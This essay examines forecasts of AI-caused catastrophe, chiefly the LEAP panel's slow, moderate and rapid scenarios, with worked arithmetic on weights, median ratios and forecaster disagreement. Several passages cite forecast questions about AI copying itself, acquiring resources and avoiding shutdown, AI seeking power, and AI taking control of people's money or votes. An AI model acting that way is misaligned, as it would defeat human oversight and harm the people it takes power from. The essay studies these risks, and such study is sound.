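The probabilities in the first three rows are higher in the rapid scenario, and together they make a catastrophe 5.4 times as likely. The last row, the chance that defences fail, is the same in both scenarios, but rapid progress could easily raise or lower it. Halving it would reduce the ratio to 2.7, and doubling it would increase the ratio to 10.8.

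AI that can design a pathogen can probably also help design a vaccine, and LEAP's experts expected rapid AI progress to save more than a million lives a year from infectious diseases by 2050. But many panelists doubted that new treatments would be the main way to save those lives in the near term, because poverty and inadequate health systems keep deaths high. The same problems would limit what a vaccine could do in a pandemic, when there would be far less time to solve them.

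Specialists can often judge one of these steps much better than the whole. A virologist, for example, may have a well-informed opinion about the third row but none about how armies will use AI. *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a separate working paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers both the danger from this route and the safeguards against it.

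A forecaster would repeat the exercise for nuclear escalation, autonomous weapons and loss of control, and combine the results. Addition works well when the risks are small. Four independent risks of 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% add to 10%, while the exact chance of at least one is 9.65%. The list will always be incomplete, so the forecaster should add some probability for routes nobody has thought of, and probably more in the rapid scenario, where AI could do many things people have never had to defend against.

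## Combining the estimates and testing the ratio

With a probability for each scenario and a risk within each, one line of arithmetic gives the overall risk. LEAP's three scenarios cover every possible 2030 without overlapping, because panelists assign any world to the description that fits it best. The overall probability of a catastrophe is therefore an average of the three risks, weighted by how likely each scenario is:

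P(catastrophe) = w(slow) × r(slow) + w(moderate) × r(moderate) + w(rapid) × r(rapid)

Here w is a scenario's weight and r is the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 within it. This rule is the law of total probability, which also gave the commuter's overall 12% chance of being late.

With weights of 28%, 49% and 23%, and the ninth wave's medians of 2% and 10%, the formula becomes

P(catastrophe) = 0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × m + 0.23 × 10% = 2.86% + 0.49m

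where m is the risk in the moderate scenario, which the Forecasting Research Institute's summary doesn't give. If m is anywhere between 2% and 10%, the total is between about 3.8% and 7.8%.

The experts' estimate without a scenario is 5%, which the formula gives when m is about 4.4%. That value is a little more than twice the slow figure and a little less than half the rapid one, which seems reasonable for a scenario in the middle.

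The same check gives surprisingly low values of m for the earlier dates. To match the experts' overall 2% by 2050, m would have to be about 1.2%, barely above the 1% for slow progress. To match their 0.3% by 2030, it would have to be about 0.1%, compared with 0.08% for slow progress. Weights of 30%, 60% and 10% give more plausible values of 2% and 0.3%, which is further weak evidence that the typical expert gave rapid progress less than 23%. The evidence is weak because m is sensitive to rounding. If the overall figure for 2050 were really 1.5% or 2.5%, the 1.2% above would become 0.1% or 2.2%.

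### How far the weights can move the total

The table applies the formula to five sets of weights. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the average economist gave rapid progress a 14% chance. Karger and colleagues note that LEAP's experts gave it a higher chance when they answered similar questions in February 2026. The median expert's answers were 24%, 50% and 20%, which the table scales up to add to 100%.

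| Weights (slow / moderate / rapid) | Total if m is 2% | Total if m is 4.4% | Total if m is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, 2025–26 (39 / 47 / 14) | 3.1% | 4.3% | 6.9% |
| LEAP experts, February 2026 (25 / 54 / 21) | 3.7% | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| LEAP experts, 2025 (28 / 49 / 23) | 3.8% | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| The illustrative update in the section on weights (11 / 52 / 37) | 5.0% | 6.2% | 9.1% |
| A forecaster who expects rapid progress (10 / 30 / 60) | 6.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% |

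In the middle column, raising the rapid weight from 23% to 60% moves the total from 5.0% to 7.5%, so a big change in expectations about AI changes the risk fairly modestly. Each percentage point of weight moved from slow to rapid adds only 0.08 points to the total, because the two risks are 8 points apart.

The total is a weighted average of the scenario estimates, so it can't exceed the highest of them, which is 10% for rapid progress. Someone who is certain of rapid progress gets exactly 10%.

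A forecaster who wants a higher total has to raise the risk within a scenario, and may have good reason to. The rapid category also includes worlds where AI far exceeds what the scenario describes. Someone who raises the rapid weight to 60% because AI has improved faster than expected probably also thinks those extreme worlds have become more likely. The 10% came from people who may have had a less extreme idea of a typical rapid world, so a forecaster who changes the weight should reconsider that figure too.

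### A panel isn't one person

These totals rest on two approximations. First, the calculation treats the 28%, 49% and 23% as probabilities, although they are forecasts of how a future panel will vote. Second, the law of total probability applies to one person's beliefs, but the 2% and 10% are medians, which may come from different people. An example with three invented forecasters, who for simplicity consider only slow and rapid progress, shows how much the use of medians can matter.

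| | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Ratio | Chance of rapid progress | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 10% | 10 | 10% | 1.9% |
| Ben | 2% | 4% | 2 | 20% | 2.4% |
| Carol | 10% | 20% | 2 | 80% | 18% |
| Median of the column | 2% | 10% | 2 | 20% | 2.4% |
| Calculated from the medians | | | 5 | | 3.6% |

The median risks are 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, as in LEAP. Their ratio is 5, but it compares Ben's answer for slow progress with Ana's for rapid progress. None of the three forecasters thinks rapid progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely, and two of them think it makes one only twice as likely.

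The ratio of the medians can also understate the median ratio. If the three pairs of answers were 1% and 10%, 2% and 20%, and 5% and 5%, the medians would still be 2% and 10%, a ratio of 5, but the median ratio would be 10. The two published medians are therefore weaker evidence of the typical expert's ratio than they seem.

The Forecasting Research Institute calculated AI's share of the total risk as the median of individual ratios. Its summary compares rapid with slow progress using only a ratio of medians. The institute has the individual answers, so it could easily publish the median of individual ratios for this comparison too.

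Individual answers can be inconsistent too. A person's overall risk estimate must be at least the probability they give rapid progress multiplied by their estimate of the risk if it happens. Someone who gives rapid progress a 40% chance, with a 10% risk in that scenario, can't consistently put the overall risk below 4%. Karger and colleagues ran a similar check on economic forecasts. On some questions, they had to drop up to a fifth of the economists' answers because the overall forecast covered too narrow a range to be consistent with the same economist's forecast for rapid progress and the probability they gave it.

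### Does faster progress cause the extra risk?

Even if every panelist gave a ratio of 5, it could have two meanings. On a causal reading, the ratio compares two worlds that differ only in the speed of AI progress and its consequences. On an evidential reading, it also reflects how a forecaster who learns that progress was rapid would revise their beliefs about what made it rapid. A forecaster could give quite different ratios under the two readings.

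Suppose that AI companies and governments may or may not compete fiercely, and that fierce competition speeds up progress and makes everyone careless. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Share of slow worlds | Share of rapid worlds | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fierce competition | 40% | 80% | 4% | 12% |
| Little competition | 60% | 20% | 0.67% | 2% |
| All worlds | 100% | 100% | 2% | 10% |

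The bottom row shows LEAP's figures, which have a ratio of 5. But within either kind of world, rapid progress only triples the risk. The rest of the gap arises because worlds with rapid progress are more often fiercely competitive. A government that slowed AI down without reducing the competition would therefore cut the risk from 12% to 4%, not to 2%.

Forecasters seem to use the evidential reading unless someone tells them not to. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 project in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics tried to work out why they disagreed. For dozens of possible events before 2030, participants gave the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happened. The question didn't specify a reading, and their written reasons suggest that most took into account everything the event would reveal about the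 world. A participant might therefore give a higher risk if the US passed strict AI rules, even if they believed the rules would help, because Congress would probably pass them only after something alarming happened.

One pair of answers suggests how unstable this can be. The worried group's median risk estimate rose from 23% to 37% if AI had by then caused escalating disasters. In a longer version of the question, with about an hour for each answer instead of ten minutes, the median fell to 17%. A disaster is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it may also frighten people into doing something about it. The two answers fit these two ways of thinking, though the questions weren't identical. LEAP's panelists disagreed about this when explaining their own forecasts.

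### Why the slow world is slow

LEAP's slow scenario doesn't specify what held AI back, and the cause could matter as much for the risk as the slowness itself.

A technical limit is probably the safest cause of slow progress, because it would hold back every developer, including the careless ones. If current methods stopped improving, AI would stay weak until someone found better ones, which could take decades.

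A chip shortage is less reassuring. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms during the shortage, though more slowly if they had few chips for experiments. When the chips arrived, developers could apply several years of improvements at once, and AI might advance suddenly in the early 2030s. Society would then have less time to adapt than it would under steady progress.

Deliberate restraint could be the best case or a fairly bad one. Developers might use the extra time to learn how to control their systems. But if only the careful developers held back, the others would catch up. And if an agreement collapsed in 2032, a rush could follow.

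Suppose a forecaster gives these causes the following weights and risks:

| Cause of slow progress | Share of slow worlds | Risk by 2100 | Rapid risk (10%) divided by this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical limit | 50% | 1% | 10 |
| Chip shortage | 25% | 4% | 2.5 |
| Deliberate restraint | 25% | 2% | 5 |

The average is 2%, although the risks it combines differ fourfold. Someone deciding whether to support restraint needs the risk under restraint, and learns little from the risk under a technical limit because nobody can choose a technical limit. If the same forecaster thought restraint would fail and gave it a 6% risk, the average would rise only to 3%, but the case for restraint would be much weaker.

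No published LEAP result separates these causes, but some questions that Rosenberg and colleagues asked come close to doing so. The table shows each group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, depending on whether a given event occurs by 2030.

| | Worried group, if it happens | Worried group, if not | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
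| Investment in AI falls | 10% | 26% | 0.05% | 0.11% |
| A six-month pause in AI development | 9% | 22% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| War between major powers | 40% | 19% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Fast gains in AI efficiency | 32% | 23% | 0.30% | 0.10% |

The first three could all slow AI progress, but the worried group associated two of them with much less risk and the other with much more. A war that stopped chip exports from Taiwan could produce LEAP's slow scenario, but the world would hardly be safe.

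The figure for the pause also looks too low to reflect only the effect of the pause itself. Six months is a small part of the time left until 2100, yet the worried group's estimate falls by more than half. Participants who imagined a pause were probably also imagining a world where people took the danger seriously and acted on it together. They gave this scenario only a 5% chance, and their estimates for it are rough, since each came from 11 people who spent about ten minutes on the question.

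AI companies' own pauses in 2026 can also be read both ways. When a company stops work on its most capable models over safety concerns, its engineers get time to fix the problem, which should lower the risk. But everyone else learns that the models were harder to control or more capable than they had assumed, which should raise their estimates of the risk. A pause of a few weeks also has almost no effect on which scenario fits 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some of LEAP's panelists took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous capabilities had already arrived.

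### Seventy years after the scenario ends

The more a slow world speeds up after 2030, the less the slow and rapid scenarios should differ by 2100.

A simple model shows how much. Assume that the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.15% once AI has reached the level of the rapid scenario and 0.02% before that. A rapid world then spends all 70 years from the end of 2030 at the higher level, and its risk by 2100 is

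1 − (1 − 0.0015)⁷⁰ = 10.0%

A slow world's risk depends on when it gets there:

| A slow world reaches the rapid level at the end of | Risk by 2100 | Ratio to the rapid world |
|---|---|---|
| 2045 | 8.2% | 1.2 |
| 2060 | 6.4% | 1.6 |
| 2080 | 3.9% | 2.5 |
| Not before 2100 | 1.4% | 7.2 |

A slow world that catches up in 2060 is far safer than a rapid one for the first 30 years. If the forecast stopped in 2050, the ratio would be 7.4. By 2100 it falls to 1.6, because both worlds have had the same dangerous technology for at least 40 years.

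LEAP's experts don't show this pattern, since their ratio is 5 for both 2050 and 2100. In this model, a slow world would have to wait until about 2096 to keep its risk down to 2%. That doesn't fit the panel's other answers, because in the eighth wave the median expert dated agreed AGI to 2050, if it comes this century. In that wave, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked when a rapid-progress world would arrive, and the answers would be a direct test.

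The experts' answers are consistent if they think a delay makes AI permanently safer. A slow world that catches up in 2060 would need a yearly risk of about 0.036% from then on, roughly a quarter of the rapid world's, to have a 2% risk. That is a substantial claim about what people would do with the extra thirty years. Some experts may believe it, but others may have been picturing 2030 when they answered a question about 2100.

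### Differences between people

The gap between LEAP's scenarios is much smaller than the gap between some forecasters. In the 2023 project, whose organisers chose people who disagreed, the worried group's estimate of 20% was about 170 times the sceptics' 0.12%. Those estimates were also for a far more extreme outcome than LEAP's, either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years.

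The project tested whether careful argument would bring the two groups' estimates closer together. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, writing in a forum and arguing in video calls, and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group had started at 25% and the sceptics at 0.10%, and their estimates hardly converged. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

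Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics stressed that killing everyone is hard, that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. The worried participants thought that many things had to go right for humanity to survive, because nobody knew how to make AI share human goals and competition pushed developers to be careless.

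Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change participants' minds. They and the participants came up with about 250, most of which would be settled by 2030, and collected forecasts on the most promising. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. The worried group gave this a 25% chance and the sceptics 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't, the worried group would become slightly less worried.

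On average across both possible answers, however, learning the result would narrow the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any single near-term question could explain about 5% to 10% of the disagreement. Faster economic growth, compulsory safety tests, and AI that writes academic articles and popular apps by itself would hardly have changed the typical participant's mind.

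This is partly arithmetic, because people's current estimate should equal the average of what they expect to believe later. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of it ever rising above 1%, so they can't expect the answer to any question about 2030 to change it much. The participants also judged each question separately, and several surprises together might have changed their minds more than the sum of the individual answers suggests.

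The groups agreed that AI will probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the worried group at 88%. They disagreed about what would follow, and when. The worried group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics, that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery.

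So a scenario about capabilities would not have settled the two groups' disagreement. The closest of their questions to rapid progress was about fast gains in AI efficiency. If those gains happened, the worried group would put the risk at 32% and the sceptics at 0.30%. The ratio between the groups would fall from about 230 to about 110, but the gap would widen from 23 to 32 percentage points.

### What the economists disagreed about

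Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects really disagree about how fast AI will improve. To test this, Karger and colleagues measured how much of economists' disagreement about GDP growth comes from their beliefs about the scenarios. They asked each economist for a low, middle and high forecast of growth, both overall and given rapid progress. They then turned the answers into probability distributions and used the probabilities each economist gave the scenarios to work out the implied forecast for slow and moderate progress combined.

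They then split up the variance, a measure of how spread out the possible outcomes are. With Y for growth and S for the scenario, the rule is

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

The first term is the average spread within a scenario, and the second is the spread between the scenarios' averages. Each term also has two parts, which come from one person's uncertainty and from disagreement between people. For growth in 2030, the economists' forecasts divide up like this:

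| Share of total variance | One person's uncertainty | Disagreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Disagreement makes up 16.4% of the variance, and almost all of it is about how AI would affect growth within each scenario. Disagreement about how likely each scenario is contributes only 0.3%. The gap is even larger for the share of Americans working or looking for work in 2050, where disagreement within scenarios accounts for about 40% of the variance and disagreement about their likelihood accounts for 0.2%.

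Beliefs about which scenario will occur matter so little partly because the economists expected similar growth in all of them. Their median forecasts for 2030 were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. The method can produce the opposite result when growth forecasts differ more between scenarios. In a hypothetical example in the paper, two forecasters expect growth of 6% or 8% with rapid progress and about 2% otherwise, and differences between scenarios account for 89% of the variance.

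LEAP's catastrophe estimates differ fivefold between scenarios, so beliefs about which scenario will happen should matter more for them than for GDP forecasts. Those beliefs probably still matter less than beliefs about how dangerous AI is. Going from the economists' weights to the 60% weight for rapid progress less than doubled the total risk, while estimates from participants in the 2023 project differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Nobody has published a breakdown of the variation in answers to LEAP's catastrophe question. Across all the questions in the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each made up about half of the variation. Disagreement made up a much smaller share in the economists' growth forecasts.

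Karger and colleagues point out that two people who both imagine "rapid progress" may have different systems in mind, and the calculation counts that difference as a disagreement about effects. They think the problem is small because people's written reasons depart from LEAP's scenario descriptions in the same way, with faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robots. That may be good enough for GDP. The problem applies just as much to catastrophe, but there the similarity is less reassuring because the abilities that those descriptions leave out matter most.

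### Finding more useful questions

If capability scenarios don't resolve most of the disagreement, other conditions might resolve more of it. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to find such conditions. The researchers interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters, and asked each to name reasonably likely events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Later events could depend on earlier ones, so the resulting questions form a tree. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions, which eight forecasters rated.

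Their measure, the value of information, combines how likely an event is with how far it would change a forecast. An event scores low if it would change the forecast a lot but almost certainly won't happen, or if it is likely but wouldn't change the forecast. The researchers express the score as a percentage of what someone would learn from finding out for certain whether AI causes the catastrophe.

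The crystal ball is a very demanding standard. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person who puts the risk at 25% and considers a question with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower the person's estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. Most people would call that question important, but its value is only about 5% of the crystal ball's.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions that will have an answer by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average.

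| | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale, and the response is ineffective | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away many people's money, movement or vote | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the technology behind current AI | 1.68% |
| A developer has to shut down an AI that seeks power | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% |
| Best popular question: success at aligning AI far smarter than humans | 0.28% |
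| Popular question: machines match human intelligence | 0.14% |

Four of the top five questions are about harm or the means to cause it. The question about machines matching human intelligence, the closest to LEAP's scenarios, scored far lower. Most of the forecasters who gave these scores were sceptical superforecasters, who tended to prefer questions about concrete harms. The specialists also valued questions about whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI, which means giving it goals that match people's.

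The top question has an unfair advantage, because a disaster that kills many people is already part of the way to extinction. The question is therefore informative, but it doesn't explain what would cause the disaster. The study also had only eight forecasters, who made quick estimates of tiny probabilities many decades ahead, and McCaslin and colleagues treat the result as preliminary.

It still suggests an improvement to LEAP's catastrophe question. After estimating the risk in the rapid scenario, panelists could say how it would change if AI had killed a large number of people by 2035 and governments had failed to respond, and then give a separate estimate for a world where governments did respond. Their answers would measure the disagreement about warnings, which a single figure of 10% doesn't show. This would add only two questions, far fewer than McCaslin and colleagues needed, and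 they say that most uses of their method should be much smaller.

### A checklist for published figures

Someone who comes across a headline such as "rapid AI progress makes catastrophe five times as likely" can check most of these points in a few minutes:

1. Find the deadline and the number of deaths or losses that counts as a catastrophe.
2. Read the scenarios themselves. Note the year in which they stop, what they leave out, and which category would take in a world more extreme than any of them.
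3. Look up the exact question behind each scenario's probability. It may have asked for something else, such as a future panel's votes.
4. Recalculate the overall risk with your own weights. A total below the lowest scenario risk or above the highest is a mistake.
5. See whether the ratio comes from two medians or from each person's own answers. Be more careful still if the smaller risk is a fraction of a percent.
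6. Before using the ratio as an argument for slowing AI down, list what else would differ between the two worlds, and decide why the slow one is slow.
7. Compare the gap between scenarios with the spread of answers within one scenario. If the spread is wider, a different panel could change the figure more than a different scenario would.
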